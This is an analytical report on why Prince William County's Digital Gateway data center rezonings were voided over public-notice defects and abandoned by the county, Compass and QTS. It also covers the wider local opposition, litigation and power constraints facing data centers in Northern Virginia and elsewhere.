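The legislature has revised the notice law repeatedly since 2022, mostly to simplify the timing rules. In 2022, it asked for a study of the many different notice requirements across state law, which became the Virginia Code Commission's *A Review of Localities' Requirements to Provide Public Notice of Intended Actions*. The 2023 changes that led to Prince William's mistake followed from that study. Two more rounds of changes came later, including an act that LegiScan's *VA HB1488* (2024) describes as standardizing notice requirements.

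The table applies each version of the state's timing rules to the notices that Prince William published on December 2 and 5 for a hearing on December 12.

| Version | Timing rules | Would the notices have complied? |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2023 | At least six days between notices; hearing five to 21 days after the second | No |
| 2023, in force at the vote | At least six days between notices; first notice no more than 14 days before the vote | No |
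| 2024 | First notice no more than 28 days before the hearing; second at least seven days before | Probably |
| 2025 | First notice no more than 28 days before the hearing; second at least five days before | Yes |

The six-day gap probably disappeared in 2024. Williams Mullen reported that it disappeared in 2025, but Plural Policy's *Planning and zoning; second public hearing notice* (2025) describes that year's act only as shortening seven days to five.

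These changes support the view that the spacing of the advertisements was minor, but they do not help the county with the drafts, because a notice must still identify where people can examine the proposed ordinance. Under Raphael's interpretation, a county that made the same mistake with its drafts today would still lose.

The legislature does not appear to have softened the notice rules in 2026, since the statute's published history listed no amendment from that year as of July 30. But legislators considered limiting who can sue. PRIA's *Contesting local governing body or board of zoning appeals land use decisions* (2026) describes a bill from Delegate Marcus Simon that would have required neighbors to prove their standing by "clear and convincing evidence," a demanding standard. A House committee approved it 13 to 8 in February, but the House sent it back and postponed it until 2027.

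Simon's bill could have changed the outcome of a case like this one. The Oak Valley neighbors relied on their own testimony about what they feared, with no noise measurements or appraisals. According to its summary, the bill also requires that a neighbor "has suffered" harm, while courts now accept future harm. Read literally, that wording could prevent almost anyone from challenging a project before construction starts.

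The Virginia General Assembly did pass a narrower change. *An Act to amend and reenact §§ 15.2-2285 and 15.2-2314* (2026) makes the 30-day deadline for challenging a rezoning "mandatory and jurisdictional," so a court cannot hear a late case. This gives developers more certainty after the deadline. The act would not have saved the Digital Gateway, because the residents sued on time.

### Whether the developers could have kept their rights

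Virginia sometimes protects owners who relied on an approval that later proves invalid or that the locality tries to change, a protection known as vested rights. According to PRIA's *Vested rights* (2026), an owner must have a significant government approval that "remains in effect" and allows a specific project, rely on it in good faith, and take on extensive obligations or substantial expenses because of it.

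The Court of Appeals interpreted this protection broadly in April 2025. In *Board of Supervisors of Prince Edward County v. Bowman*, landowners put up a flagpole with a county permit and flew a Confederate flag from it. After complaints, the county said the permit contained errors and might have been void from the start. The court ruled for the landowners, holding that their vested right would protect them even if the permit was void. McGuireWoods' *Court of Appeals Confirms Vested Rights Doctrine in Virginia* described the decision as a useful defense for building projects. The two lawyers who wrote it also represented QTS's companies in the Digital Gateway appeal.

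The Digital Gateway developers would have had a much harder case to make. The flagpole was already standing when the county objected, but neither QTS nor Compass had built a data center. Residents had sued within a month of the vote, so the developers could hardly say they believed the approval was secure when they spent money later. If Haddow's account of the county attorney's email is right, they had accepted the risk of a lawsuit even before the vote. They had spent money on studies and plans, but much of that spending came before the approval and so could not have relied on it. Raphael's appeal ruling does not discuss vested rights.

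The courts also kept the developers from strengthening such a claim during the appeal. Potomac Local's *Judge Refuses to Stay Ruling Voiding Prince William Digital Gateway Rezonings* reports that Irving refused to put her ruling on hold after homeowners argued that doing so would let the developers push ahead. The Court of Appeals later suspended most of her ruling but still barred construction and any disturbance of the land.

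In 2026 the legislature expanded vested rights for housing only. Under the new law, an owner with vested rights in a residential project keeps them if a local court later rules against a zoning amendment affecting at least 25 parcels (Virginia Association of Counties [VACo], 2026). This would help a home builder whose project depended on a citywide zoning code like Charlottesville's. The law does not protect a project when the lawsuit directly challenges that project's own approval, so it would not have saved the Digital Gateway even if it had covered data centers.

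## Why the county, Compass and QTS gave up

After the Court of Appeals ruled on March 31, 2026, the county, Compass and QTS had until April 30 to ask the Supreme Court of Virginia to review the decision. The county and Compass chose not to. QTS appealed on the last day and withdrew nine weeks later, so the supreme court never ruled on whether the rezonings were valid.

### The county and Compass drop out

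On April 14, after a closed session, all eight supervisors voted to stop defending the rezonings. The county had by then spent $1.72 million on the case, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the resolution let the county attorney make further legal filings only if a court required them. The supervisors had apparently decided a week earlier, since Development Docket (2026), citing the Virginia Mercury, reported that they passed a resolution on April 7 telling the county's lawyers not to appeal.

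Victor Angry, who had made the motion to approve the rezonings in 2023, was among the supervisors who voted to give up. Because the board discussed the case in private, it is hard to tell whether the campus's remaining supporters had changed their minds or simply expected to lose in court.

Compass's lawyer announced its decision late on April 28. The next day the company's president, AJ Byers, said that "recent legal actions and compounding regulatory hurdles" had left no workable way forward, according to Compass Datacenters' *Statement Regarding Digital Gateway Project* (2026). He did not name the hurdles. Bloomberg reported that Compass had cited public opposition and lawmakers' hesitation over tax breaks, according to The Real Deal's *Brookfield affiliate abandons Virginia data center over administrative snafu* (2026).

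The tax break was probably Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers, which costs the state nearly $2 billion a year. Senate Democrats, led by finance chair Louise Lucas, wanted to end or phase it out in 2026. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats wanted to keep or reform it, and the dispute helped hold up the state budget, Potomac Local News reported. Compass would have had to decide whether to keep paying for an appeal without knowing how the state would tax the equipment in its buildings.

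Compass's chief executive, Chris Crosby, put more weight on local politics. At an industry conference on May 13, he said the courts had struck down the rezoning on a "technicality," but that the process had shown the county did not want the campus. He said Compass would "just leave" and "go to another spot."

Leaving was also fairly cheap for Compass. According to Bisnow's *Compass Datacenters CEO On Walking Away From 12M SF Project*, it had spent $40 million on the project, and Crosby said it would have invested $15 billion. The loss was less than 0.3 percent of the planned investment, and another few years in court would have added to it with no guarantee of winning.

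### QTS appeals alone

QTS filed its appeal less than three hours before the deadline. A spokesperson said the company remained "committed to the project." QTS argued that the residents who sued had been "fully aware" of the proposed rezonings and that the Court of Appeals had relied on "highly technical notice provisions that harmed no one," according to Bisnow's *Blackstone's QTS Files Appeal To Save Massive Virginia Data Center Campus*.

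QTS had already lost in the Court of Appeals with much the same argument. It had some reason to try again, because the supreme court could reconsider its own precedents on notice errors, while the lower court had to follow them. But the supreme court did not have to take the case. A panel of three justices would first hear brief arguments from QTS alone, probably in late May or early June, according to Kraft in *What's next for the Digital Gateway data center appeal*.

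The Oak Valley Homeowners Association and other landowners asked the court on May 21 not to hear the case. They defended the lower courts' reading of the law and added a new argument. Because the board had not appealed, they said, the court could not help QTS without ordering an absent party to carry out the rezonings, so any ruling would be an "impermissible advisory opinion," according to Bisnow's *Landowners Urge Virginia Top Court To Pass On Blackstone's Digital Gateway Fight*.

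The landowners' argument might not have worked. QTS's companies were defendants in their own right, and if the supreme court had reversed the lower courts, the 2023 ordinances would presumably have taken effect again without a new vote. But the argument reflected a practical problem, because even if QTS had won, it would have needed permits and other approvals for years from a county that no longer supported the campus.

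The American Battlefield Trust also opposed the appeal. According to its news release, it told the court that QTS seemed to think the project's size "should overawe both its opponents and the legal notice requirements."

#### The withdrawal

QTS withdrew on July 2 without explaining why. Its filing said the company had decided "after careful consideration" and listed the investment, tax revenue and jobs the county would have received, according to w.media's *QTS walks away from 2,100-acre Digital Gateway project in Northern Virgina* (2026). QTS also said Virginia remained important to its business and pointed to about $5 billion it had invested in the Richmond area, as The Next Web's *Blackstone’s QTS terminates its Digital Gateway data centre project in Virginia* (2026) reported.

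Bloomberg attributed QTS's decision to withdraw to years of litigation, regulatory setbacks and a growing risk that the company could not complete the project as planned, according to CRE Daily's *QTS Walks Away From Virginia’s Digital Gateway*. Virginia had also recently approved a tax on the energy that data centers use. CRE Daily added that Compass's departure had left QTS with more of the risk, particularly for the utility upgrades the campus needed.

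The county and Compass had both dropped out before QTS appealed, so their exits do not explain why QTS changed course between April and July. The energy tax might explain the change, if QTS learned of it during those weeks. QTS may also have been less committed in April than it said. Filing an appeal just before the deadline kept the project alive while the company decided what to do, and cost very little compared with the project.

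QTS may have been pulling back from Prince William County more generally. SentiSense's *Blackstone's QTS Abandons Several Data Center Projects*, a brief news summary, says QTS also dropped plans for a separate campus there. If that is right, the court rulings were probably not its only reason for leaving, since they did not affect that site.

### Why nobody held a new vote

Mac Haddow of the Oak Valley association called readvertising the hearing "the obvious solution." The project's supporters at first had reasons to avoid the delay this would cause, and after January 2024 they no longer had the votes.

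County Attorney Michelle Robl had warned the board in a November 2023 memo that opponents could argue its vote "would be invalid," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026). A lawful hearing was still possible before the end of the year, but supporters were short of time.

Ann Wheeler's term as chair was about to end. Residents had tried and failed to recall her over the project, but Deshundra Jefferson then defeated her in the Democratic primary. That summer, Supervisor Jeanine Lawson proposed delaying land-use votes until the newly elected board took office. The board rejected the idea. Wheeler said, "we need to continue governing through the end of the year," according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors kill measure that could have delayed vote* (2023).

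QTS also had a deadline. In October 2023, Virginia Lawyers Weekly described a legal dispute between QTS's company, GW Acquisition, and several owners who had agreed to sell but would not approve the proffers. If their refusal kept the county from approving the rezonings before December 30, 2023, the sale contracts for every landowner in the project could be terminated. QTS might have been able to negotiate extensions, but owners who wanted more money or had changed their minds could have refused.

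The rezonings passed by four votes to three, with Kenny Boddye abstaining. After January 1, 2024, with Jefferson in Wheeler's seat and every other seat voting as before, they would have failed by four to three. If Boddye had supported them, the resulting tie would also have blocked the project.

That gave the developers good reason to stay in court. A win would preserve the approval on the terms they had negotiated in 2023. If they asked for a new vote instead, the board could reject the campus or demand stricter conditions. The first applications had also taken more than a year to reach a vote.

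By 2026 a new vote looked even less likely to succeed. In a Washington Post-Schar School poll that April, 59 percent of Virginia voters opposed new data centers, up from 24 percent in 2023, according to the American Battlefield Trust. In July the board voted 8–0 against Dulles South, another campus of nearly 2,000 acres in the Gainesville district, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*. QTS had already given up by then, but the vote makes it very likely that the same supervisors would have rejected a new application for Pageland Lane.

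### What ended the project

Betsy Merritt, deputy general counsel at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, said public opposition, and elected officials' respect for it, was "ultimately what killed the project itself," according to All Virginia News. She told Northern Virginia Magazine that by the time of the court ruling, the board members who supported the campus had been voted out and the new board would not have approved it.

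Merritt overstated how much the board had changed, since Angry was still a supervisor in April 2026. But the majority in favor of the campus was so narrow that replacing Wheeler was enough to end it.

The project had been losing support on the board for some time before that. In July 2021, a little over half of the residents who spoke wanted the board to start studying the idea, according to the Occoquan District newsletter *Board Vote Initiates Study Phase for Pageland, Compton CPAs*. The plan amendment passed five to two in November 2022. Pete Candland, who then held the Gainesville seat, owned property in the planned data center area and had to stay out of every data center vote. He also faced a recall petition, and he resigned that December. Bob Weir, a firm opponent of the project, held the seat by the time of the rezoning vote.

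The case against Merritt's view is strong. Opponents had failed to stop the plan amendment, recall Wheeler or postpone the hearing, and the board approved the rezonings despite their opposition. The courts then voided that approval for reasons unrelated to the campus's popularity. If the county had advertised properly and released the drafts on time, Jefferson would have taken office with valid rezonings in place. Her board would have found those much harder to undo, especially once the developers had spent money relying on them.

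The new board's conduct supports this argument. It defended the rezonings for more than two years after Jefferson became chair. Potomac Local News reported that State Senator Danica Roem urged the board to "cut its losses," but it appealed Judge Irving's ruling anyway and gave up only after losing a second time.

The rezonings may have had legal problems beyond the notice defects. w.media reports that Irving also found that the county had not sufficiently reviewed the project and had unlawfully waived important studies. Most accounts of the ruling mention only the notice defects, and the Court of Appeals decided the case on those. But if w.media is right, better public notice might not have saved the approval.

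The notice error and the opposition were also connected. The county missed the first advertisement by accident, but the board chose to proceed after its lawyer warned it. The board probably would have been more willing to wait if Wheeler had won her primary, because the same majority could have voted again in January. QTS's contract deadline would still have been a reason to hurry, but the company could have tried to extend that deadline, unlike the end of Wheeler's term.

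#### Regulation and better sites

State policy is a less convincing explanation for the whole collapse. The fight over the sales tax exemption came after Irving voided the rezonings, and it affected data centers throughout Virginia. It could have made Compass and QTS less willing to spend more on a project already in trouble, but there is little sign that either would have abandoned a valid approval because of it.

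In *Doomed from the start* (2026), Evelyn Lifton argues that the developers chose a bad site. Lifton is a researcher at GatherGov, a company that tracks local government meetings. She cites a shortage of grid capacity, five-year waits for substation equipment and a county that already had too many data centers. She also notes that data centers reduce the county's state school aid because they make it look wealthier under the state's funding formula.

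These difficulties were real, but they do not show that failure was inevitable. Lifton counts the Digital Gateway among the projects the county turned down, but the board approved it. She also cites a backlog of 25 to 30 years at PJM, the regional grid operator, but PJM's interconnection queue is mainly for power plants that would supply the grid, not for data centers that would draw from it. Compass and QTS were still defending their rezonings in early 2026, so they evidently thought the site was worth having.

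Having other places to build made it easier for the companies to leave. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, told Northern Virginia Magazine that the search for power and local opposition were pushing investment inland, toward Texas and the Midwest. Crosby similarly said that capital could go to places that wanted data centers. This helps explain why the companies did not start over in Prince William, but they could also have built elsewhere in 2023 and chose to stay.

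Most likely, the notice failures invalidated an approval that would otherwise have survived, and by then public opposition had made it impossible to get a new one. Regulation, cost and the appeal of other sites probably had more effect on when each company left than on whether the campus could go ahead. Merritt is right that opposition kept anyone from fixing the mistake, but opposition alone had not been enough to stop the project.

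Evidence that is still private could change this assessment. Records of the board's closed sessions in December 2023 might show whether supporters refused to wait because of Wheeler's departure, QTS's contracts or something else. The companies' internal documents could show whether they ever asked supervisors about a new vote. Lifton's argument would be much stronger if the companies' agreements with Dominion showed that the utility could not have supplied the campus for many years, and weaker if Dominion had promised early power.

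### What happened to the landowners

Because the rezonings failed, many people on Pageland Lane who had contracts to sell their property were unable to complete the sale. The developers had signed agreements with nearly 100 residents, according to InsideNoVa's *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project* (2026). Some of these agreements dated from 2022 and covered entire neighborhoods. Potomac Local News' *Compass Drops Appeal on Digital Gateway* reported that Compass's exit would probably end contracts that had kept more than 90 owners waiting.

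One landowner said in May 2026 that the families along the road were asking, "OK, what do we do right now?" They had spent years unable to sell to anyone else and unsure whether to repair or improve houses that a developer might demolish.

Mary Ann Ghadban and several other owners were by then suing QTS in federal court to get out of their contracts. Ghadban's sale depended on the rezoning. The judge paused the case until the Supreme Court of Virginia resolved the zoning dispute, and also ordered both sides to submit a status report by October 30, 2026, according to Potomac Local News' *Pageland Lane Suit Against QTS Developer Paused*. There appears to have been no public reporting since then on what they told the judge or whether the suit has resumed.

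QTS's withdrawal removed the reason for the pause and may have ended much of the dispute, since QTS has little reason to insist on buying land for a project it has dropped. The two sides could still disagree over money, such as deposits or compensation for the years the owners spent under contract.

Some owners are also disputing their taxes with the county. The rezonings sharply raised their assessments, and Data Center Dynamics reported that landowners sued over the higher bills. The 2026 ruling might help them, since the void rezonings never legally allowed data centers on their land. The county could respond that buyers were still willing to pay more for the land while the appeals continued.

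### What can be built there now

The land has returned to its earlier, mostly agricultural zoning. At the usual limit of one house per ten acres, the 1,760 acres could hold at most about 176 homes, instead of 22.2 million square feet of data centers. The real number would probably be lower because of streams, wetlands and the shapes of existing lots.

The county's long-term plan still provides for technology development in the corridor. In 2021, the board proposed redesignating the corridor as "Technology / Flex," a category for business and technology uses, according to Prince William County. The courts upheld the plan amendment that followed, and there is no public sign that the board has moved to repeal it.

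Supervisors who oppose data centers on Pageland Lane can still vote against any new application. But as long as the amendment remains in place, a developer would not have to persuade the county to change its plan first. The developer of Dulles South tried to do that and failed. All of the board's seats are up for election in 2027, and a future board that wanted the campus could consider new rezonings without first changing the plan.

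## What the outcome means for building data centers

Local opponents have clearly made it harder to build data centers in Northern Virginia. Their effect on the country as a whole is less certain, because they have only delayed many projects, and companies can often build elsewhere. The collapse of a project as large as Digital Gateway could mean that local opposition now limits how fast companies can add computing capacity for AI, or that it mostly changes where they build.

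### What Prince William County still allows

On July 7, 2026, five days after QTS gave up, the board unanimously rejected another data center campus, Dulles South. It would have had up to 43 million square feet of industrial space, nearly twice the floor area of the Digital Gateway, on about 1,940 acres, according to Potomac Local News' *Prince William Board Rejects Dulles South Data Center Proposal in Gainesville* (2026). The site was north of the Digital Gateway, along the Loudoun County border, according to Williams's *Prince William County Votes Against Massive Data Center Plan* (2026).

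The developer wanted a plan amendment like the one the board made for Pageland Lane in 2022. County staff recommended against it, partly because they expected daily vehicle trips in the area to rise from 2,535 to about 43,570. Supporters asked the board to let the proposal continue so the county could study it. One landowner cited a projection of $38 billion in revenue over 20 years, an average of $1.9 billion a year. That looks too high, because 43 million square feet would bring in about $1.4 billion a year at the rate the county collected in 2025, and only after companies had built and equipped all of it.

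On September 22 the board also ended most by-right development of data centers, which is construction that zoning allows without a board vote on the project. Since 2016, companies could build this way in the county's Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District. The board voted unanimously to shrink the district and generally require a special use permit for new data centers outside it, according to Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*. The board decides on each permit after a public hearing.

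Lewis reports that the permit rule applies outside the district and that by-right approval has ended countywide. Both could be true in practice if the smaller district contains little besides existing and approved projects. In June, Potomac Local News' *Prince William Supervisors Eye Data Center Overlay End* (2026) described a plan to keep those projects in the district and require permits for future ones.

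| Type of project | What the developer needs now |
|---|---|
| Already built, under construction or covered by an existing site plan | No new vote |
| New data center outside the smaller district, on land already zoned for business or industry | Usually a special use permit |
| New data center on farmland, such as Pageland Lane | A rezoning, as before |

The new rules exempt the 17 buildings that were under construction at the end of 2025, so the county will keep gaining data centers for some time. The rules matter more for land where an owner could have replaced something else with a data center. They could save Jiffy Lube Live, a large outdoor concert venue, according to Kiser's *Prince William County Mulls Ending By-Right Data Center Development* (2026).

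At the same meeting, the board unanimously rejected a substation that Dominion Energy wanted to build along Vint Hill Road. Substations reduce the voltage of electricity from transmission lines so customers can use it. Dominion said the project was essential to a reliable grid for homes, schools and hospitals as well as data centers. Rejecting a substation gives a county some control over data centers it has already approved, but it can also affect everyone else who uses the local grid.

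### Power and substations in Loudoun County

Loudoun County has gone further than Prince William. It ended by-right development of data centers in March 2025, so each new application now needs public hearings and a vote by the county's elected supervisors. On November 17, 2026, the supervisors voted to pause approvals of data centers and substations for up to 12 months, according to Cornfield's *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (2026). Yurrita (2026) reported the pause as 10 months in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*.

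The pause does not stop every project. Loudoun exempted 23 planned data centers from its 2025 rules, and supervisors later delayed a vote on ending that exemption because they wanted to avoid lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*. The supervisors can also make exceptions to the pause for projects the electric grid needs.

Supervisors had used a similar distinction to decide on substations before the pause. In September they rejected one near Dulles Airport that the county said was not a "grid reliability" project. They worried that it would attract more large users of electricity and require new high-voltage lines. On November 5 they approved Dominion's Golden Substation in Sterling, which supporters said eastern Loudoun needed for reliability.

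The Golden vote also shows that zoning approval does not guarantee a data center will get electricity. Vantage Data Centers was running a nearby campus on natural gas turbines around the clock because Dominion had said it could not supply power until 2040. Residents complained for months about the turbines' fumes and high-pitched noise. Before the vote, Dominion agreed to supply the campus in about two years, and Vantage would then remove the turbines, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026).

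Power shortages and local opposition can make each other worse. A company that cannot get power from the grid may install turbines, which anger the neighbors. The neighbors then press the county to reject more data centers and substations, and without new substations the company has a harder time replacing the turbines with grid power.

The Digital Gateway might have faced the same problem, since it would also have relied on Dominion for much of its power. If Dominion had made QTS and Compass wait as long as Vantage expected to, the campus would have added little computing capacity before 2040, even with valid rezonings in 2023. Dominion's offer to Vantage shows that such dates can change, though, so 2040 is not a forecast for Pageland Lane.

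### The state tax dispute

The sales tax exemption that Virginia's legislators fought over in 2026 costs the state nearly $2 billion a year and saves any company equipping a large data center a lot of money.

The sales tax in Northern Virginia is 6 percent, so without the exemption, $400 million worth of computers would cost about $24 million more. A company would pay the tax again each time it replaced them. This would add significantly to its costs, but less than the property tax Prince William County already charges on the same equipment.

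By July Virginia had also approved its new tax on data centers' energy use. Unlike county zoning rules, the tax applies statewide, so companies can't avoid it by moving from Prince William to another Virginia county. It gives them a reason to compare Virginia with other states, many of which also exempt data center equipment from sales tax.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs, publishes the most widely cited national count of data center projects blocked or delayed by local opposition. Its *Q1 2026* found at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, from January to March 2026. That was about as many projects as in all of 2025, when the total value was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026).

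Opposition has also become more organized. Fortune (2026) reported that the tracker counted 833 active groups in 49 states, up from 396 at the end of 2025. An earlier report from the tracker found at least 142 groups in 24 states.

The $130 billion is not a good measure of lost capacity because it combines projects that opponents blocked with those they only delayed. Data Center Watch's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists $18 billion of projects blocked and another $46 billion delayed over two years. If the same proportions held in early 2026, opponents would have blocked about $37 billion and delayed about $93 billion. The actual split could be quite different, since opponents have become stronger.

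Developers often consider several sites before choosing one, so a company that loses a vote in one county may build in another. The tracker would count the first project as blocked, even though the country's new capacity might only be delayed. To measure lost capacity, researchers would need to follow each project for several years and see what the company built instead.

Deciding which projects opponents stopped is also hard. A tracker could reasonably count the Digital Gateway as blocked by local opposition, or attribute at least part of the loss to the county's mistakes with its public notice. Large projects like this one can also greatly change the totals. The $24.7 billion in investment that the county forecast equals nearly a fifth of the value the tracker reported for the whole quarter.

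Data Center Watch sells presentations of its findings, so it benefits from interest in the subject. Still, the increase it reports is probably real, because the numbers of groups and affected projects both rose sharply. Its count is a better measure of the disruption opponents cause than of the computing capacity the country has lost.

### Lawsuits over bans and denials

Developers have started to challenge local restrictions in court. They argue, among other things, that officials exceeded their authority and violated companies' rights to due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*.

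In North Carolina, a state judge exempted a developer from Chatham County's one-year ban on new data centers, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The county adopted the ban in February, after the developer had proposed a 750-megawatt project and spent $11 million on it. The developer was planning to serve cryptocurrency mining, so the ruling may not directly add capacity for AI, but it suggests that a ban can be vulnerable when a county adopts it after a company has started spending money.

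A case in Texas could have wider effects. In early May 2026, Hill County commissioners voted three to two to ban new data centers outside its cities for a year. RCM Hill, a company with rights to buy 800 acres there, sued in federal court for $100 million, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026).

RCM Hill's first main argument is that Texas counties have only the powers that state law gives them, and no law lets them ban data centers. Its second is that the ban made its purchase rights worthless, so the county must pay compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without paying for it.

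The argument about county powers is probably stronger. K&L Gates, a law firm that advises developers, expects it to be the main argument in Texas. The compensation claim has to overcome a 2002 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. RCM Hill can still argue that it deserves payment because of how much it lost and what it reasonably expected when it acquired its rights. But a one-year ban leaves the land available for data centers later, so it is hard to argue that the rights have lost all their value.

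Two companies have also sued Loudoun County over projects that supervisors rejected before the November pause. Quantum Park LLC wants $184 million because supervisors would not let it expand the building area on an approved campus. Ox LLC wants $160 million, apparently over the substation near Dulles Airport, according to Voltgrid News' *Loudoun County Sued for $334M Over Data Center, Substation Denials* (2026). The two claims total $344 million, not the $334 million in the headline.

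Kristen Umstattd, a Loudoun supervisor who had voted against rejecting Quantum Park's request, told residents that paying both claims would cost as much as a 20 percent increase in their real estate tax bills. Having to pay such claims would make denying a project much riskier for a county. Prince William spent $1.72 million defending its approval of the Digital Gateway, about 0.5 percent of what the two companies want from Loudoun.

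The companies will probably struggle to win that much. Virginia courts usually uphold a zoning decision if reasonable people could disagree about it. Loudoun's supervisors gave several reasons for rejecting Quantum Park's request, including strain on the grid and conflict with the county's long-term plan. No court had ruled on either claim by late November. The threat of lawsuits can still protect projects without a trial, as it did when Loudoun delayed its vote on the 23 exempt data centers.

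*Residents sue Sangamon County, CyrusOne* (Raju, 2026) reports that residents are also suing. In July, several people living within about a mile of a planned CyrusOne data center in Illinois asked a court to overturn Sangamon County's approval. A county can therefore be sued whether it approves or rejects a data center, and a developer can face a lawsuit even after its project is approved.

### Where companies are building instead

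QTS has found another very large site, in Salem Township, Pennsylvania. It paid 96 landowners more than $500 million for about 1,700 acres, nearly twice as much land as its two Digital Gateway rezonings covered. The land is next to an Amazon site near a nuclear power plant, and Jack Sordoni, who organized the sale, expects QTS to build 12 to 17 data centers there, according to Go Lackawanna's *96 Salem Twp. landowners complete historic 1,700-acre sale*.

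The land was much cheaper than in Prince William County. QTS paid around $300,000 an acre, while data center land in Prince William sold for at least $2.3 million an acre in 2025. At the Prince William price, 1,700 acres would have cost about $3.9 billion.

QTS also faced less local resistance in Salem Township. Township supervisors approved the project, and the township will receive $9 million for emergency services, roads and other needs. The landowners negotiated as a group, as many did on Pageland Lane, but the Pennsylvania owners have been paid. This favorable account comes mostly from Sordoni, who arranged the deal, and from people who sold their land or worked for the township, and neighbors who did not sell might describe it differently.

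QTS's land deal in Salem Township shows that it can still find land for a huge campus, but not that the Digital Gateway's capacity moved there. Buying land from 96 owners takes a long time, so QTS was probably working on the deal well before it left Prince William. A company with enough money and customers might have built both campuses.

The shift toward Texas and the Midwest that John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group described is also hard to interpret. Either available power or local opposition could explain why a company prefers Texas, and he gave no figures to separate the two in the All Virginia News summary. Power has affected where companies build before, as grid delays in Loudoun helped first bring developers to Prince William.

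A developer who is blocked in Prince William County now has fewer alternatives nearby. Fairfax County tightened its data center rules in 2024, according to Bean Kinney's *Data Center Infrastructure Under Siege*. Across the Potomac in Maryland, Montgomery County paused new permit applications in June 2026, Prince George's County adopted a two-year ban in July, and Frederick and Baltimore counties adopted pauses, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026).

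How much the outcome matters depends on the type of computing. Companies can train AI models far from the people who use them, so rural Pennsylvania or Texas may be as good as Virginia. Some cloud services need very fast connections to customers or to other data centers, and for them Northern Virginia's existing fiber-optic network is harder to replace. Opposition there probably hurts those services more than AI training.

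Data centers also face opposition in Texas and the Midwest, as the lawsuits in Hill and Sangamon counties show. Companies can keep moving projects as long as enough communities want data centers and have the electricity for them. If opposition continues to spread, each move will take longer, and the delays could eventually limit national data center growth even if most projects get built somewhere.

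### How much capacity the country lost

Opponents estimated that the Digital Gateway would have used 3 to 6 gigawatts. The American Battlefield Trust has also estimated up to 9 gigawatts, but it compared the campus's demand to that of over 2 million homes, and 9 gigawatts is nearly four times what that many homes would use. Nine gigawatts would be around 400 watts per square foot, about three times the power density of the Frederick County campus in Maryland.

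The loss of the Digital Gateway is small compared with national data center growth. The county expected QTS and Compass to take about 20 years to build the campus. Its 3 to 6 gigawatts would have been a lot of power for one campus, but spread evenly over that time, it comes to 0.15 to 0.3 gigawatts a year. American data centers already use tens of gigawatts, and companies are adding several more each year.

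The loss of the campus is more noticeable locally. If the 4.5 million square feet of data centers under construction in Prince William County at the end of 2025 use power at the same density as the Frederick campus, they will need about 0.6 gigawatts. That equals what the Digital Gateway would have added in two to four years of average growth. The county was therefore already adding data centers on a similar scale without the campus, although it will eventually need new sites to continue.

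Spending on the campus would also have been small compared with the largest technology companies' total spending. The county's forecast of $24.7 billion over 20 years averages a little over $1.2 billion a year. Together, those companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centers and the computers inside them. The forecast dates from 2022 and is probably too low for buildings full of AI chips, but even five times as much would be only a few percent of their spending.

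These averages understate the loss if QTS and Compass would have built most of the campus quickly. AI companies want capacity now, and a site with several gigawatts available by 2030 would have been unusually valuable. Pageland Lane could have been such a site only if Dominion could have delivered that much power by then, and Vantage's experience in Loudoun is a reason to doubt it.

One canceled campus therefore had little effect on the national total. The Data Center Watch figures are more worrying for the industry, because $130 billion of projects in a single quarter is large even compared with what the biggest companies spend. If most of those projects were canceled and not replaced, local opposition would seriously limit AI computing. So far, the evidence is stronger that opponents delay projects and change where companies build.

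### What this case changed

Most of the restrictions in Northern Virginia began before the Digital Gateway failed. Fairfax changed its rules in September 2024 and Loudoun ended by-right development in March 2025, both before Judge Irving voided the rezonings in August 2025. The dispute over the December 2023 vote may have encouraged these changes, but they came too early to be a response to the courts' decisions.

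Loudoun's later pause also had its own causes. Supervisor Juli Briskman said she wanted to stop considering applications until the county finished reviewing its standards for data centers, substations and on-site power, according to News From The States. Loudoun had planned a second phase of that review when it changed its rules in 2025.

Prince William had also been moving for years toward its decision to end by-right development. In April 2024 a county advisory commission urged the board to look at ways to pause approvals, including eliminating the special district, according to the Prince William County Sustainability Commission's *Sustainability Commission Recommendations for a Strategic Framework to Mitigate Data Center Impacts* (2026). In 2025 Supervisor Kenny Boddye, whose abstention had let the Digital Gateway pass, told staff to start work on eliminating the district. The board told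 staff to resume that work on June 9, 2026, before QTS gave up.

The project's collapse may have sped up that last decision, or staff may simply have finished early. In June, the county expected a final vote in late 2026 or early 2027, but the board voted in September.

The Digital Gateway is more clearly connected to the board's rejection of Dulles South. Victor Angry, who had moved to approve the Digital Gateway in 2023, now argued that after its experience with that project, the county should pause so residents could help decide what they wanted. But the board might well have rejected Dulles South anyway, because staff had their own objections to it and it was about twice as large as the Digital Gateway, which had divided the county for five years.

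The case most directly affects how Virginia counties hold hearings, because Judge Raphael's ruling on draft ordinances still stands. Prince William's new permit rule makes careful notice even more important, because data centers that once needed no vote will now need a public hearing, and opponents can check the notice for each one.
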